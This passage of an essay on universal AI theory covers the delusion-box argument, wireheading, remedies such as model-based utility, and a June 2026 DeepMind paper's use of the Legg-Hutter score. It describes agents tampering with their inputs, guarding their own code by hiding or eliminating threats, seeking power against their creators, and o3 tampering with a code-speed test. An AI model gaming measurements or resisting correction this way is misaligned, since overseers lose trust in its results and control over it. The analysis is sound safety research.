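For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument takes only a few lines. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it does not use it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least P, because it yields the full reward whenever the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

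P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure that the box exists, and if r is 0.9, by the time it is 91 per cent sure. It may start earlier in either case.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose it would take ten steps to achieve the goal honestly, while the box can produce convincing observations in three. Using the box is better once P exceeds 2^(3−10), which is about 0.8 per cent.

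The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for observations it wrote itself, because they contain no information about the world outside the delusion box. Ring and Orseau argue this for the version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

They then removed another unrealistic assumption by letting the environment read and change the agent's code. An agent that has set its reward permanently to the maximum has nothing more to gain, but it can lose that reward if something rewrites its program. In a simplified case with only one possible replacement program, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its original code. Before using the box, the goal-seeking agent might seek a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

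Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems. They assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be that the box exists, although an AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never try the box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), a reply by Hibbard, notes that the arguments are not complete proofs and are not specific to AIXI. The second point makes the results more relevant to real systems, because the argument depends on the agent planning for the reward it will observe and works the same way if the agent considers only a few computable environments.

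In one example from the demonstration program described in *AIXIjs* (2017), an agent moves around a grid where one tile lets it change its sensors so that every reward reads as about 10^16. *AIXIjs* calls going to that tile almost by definition the most rational choice for a reinforcement learner.

### Reward hacking and whether anyone needed the theory

Recent AI models sometimes interfere with how people measure their work, a behaviour known as reward hacking. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a case in which OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code. The model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a step that kept the timing accurate.

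The o3 model's tampering with a test of its code clearly resembles the use of a delusion box, since both improve the measurement instead of the thing it was meant to measure, but the mechanisms may be quite different. Ring and Orseau's agent changes its own inputs because it calculates that this will bring more reward. Nothing in o3's behaviour shows that it was planning to receive a reward. Training might have strengthened habits that happened to earn high scores in earlier tasks. A model could acquire such habits without any idea of what a reward is, and the delusion-box argument would then be of little help in predicting when it uses them.

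Much reward hacking also requires no tampering. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that earns rewards for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to drive in circles. Its sensors and rewards work correctly, but the designer has rewarded the wrong thing.

People foresaw the general problem without the formalism. James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats would work for electrical stimulation of certain areas of their own brains, a study cited in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. "Wireheading" is now the usual name for an agent taking control of its own reward signal. Before Ring and Orseau's paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky had also argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

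The formal version added a comparison between agents with different goals. It showed that the problem is not limited to rewards, since agents that pursue observable goals or correct predictions also use the box, and that curiosity may provide some protection. It also showed that greater intelligence would not keep an agent out of the box by helping it recognize the deception, because the reinforcement-learning agent is not deceived. That agent can receive accurate information about the world and still prefer the box, because its utility depends only on the reward signal.

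Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that this problem could be remedied by calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. A cleaning robot designed this way gains nothing by covering its camera, because its model still contains the dirt. The remedy depends on an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a poor model will fail in simpler and more serious ways anyway, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

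*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead treats rewards as evidence about an unknown true utility function. A sensor that always reads 1 provides no evidence about that function, so an agent that wants to satisfy the function has less reason to tamper with the sensor. Wyeth and Hutter have since extended AIXI to a wide class of utility functions. They were motivated partly by the argument that a reward-maximising agent would seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose.

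The delusion box is therefore a reasonable but limited success for unbounded analysis. The theory identified a failure that faster computers would not fix and helped people compare remedies. It could not predict how often a trained model would tamper with a test, or which training methods would make tampering more likely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested experiments that attach delusion boxes to ordinary learning environments or, better still, use environments in which agents can distort their own perceptions by natural means.

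### Υ as a scale for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026, uses the theory more loosely to discuss how AI might progress from roughly human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Genewein and colleagues use Υ, which they call the Legg-Hutter score, as a continuum with AIXI at the top. They say that because the scale is continuous, they do not need to define the exact scores at which AGI and ASI begin.

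They state that their use of the score is "not literal" and is meant to give formal grounding to the question of what happens as we judge systems on larger and larger classes of tasks. This avoids claiming a measurement that nobody can make, but it also means that the formula contributes little to their working definitions, which someone could understand and dispute without having heard of Υ. They describe AGI as about as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. An ASI should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

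Their forecasts do not depend on the formula either. They estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, by multiplying yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. Whether this growth will produce superintelligence is an empirical question, and they stress how uncertain the answer is.

The continuum supports the modest claim that nothing in the definition of intelligence sets a limit at the human level. But it does not show that anyone can build the systems higher on it, and the order of systems along it depends on the reference machine. Genewein and colleagues also expect actual progress to be uneven, with systems far above people at some tasks and below them at others. A single score hides those differences, which may determine how a system can help or harm society.

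They acknowledge that modern AI developments are arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory", and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not immediately enough to build a modern combustion engine. The comparison favours AIXI, because engineers can calculate the limits that thermodynamics sets. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can be at most 50 per cent efficient, so an engineer whose engine reaches 30 per cent knows that it achieves three-fifths of what is possible. Nobody can calculate what fraction of AIXI's score a language model achieves.
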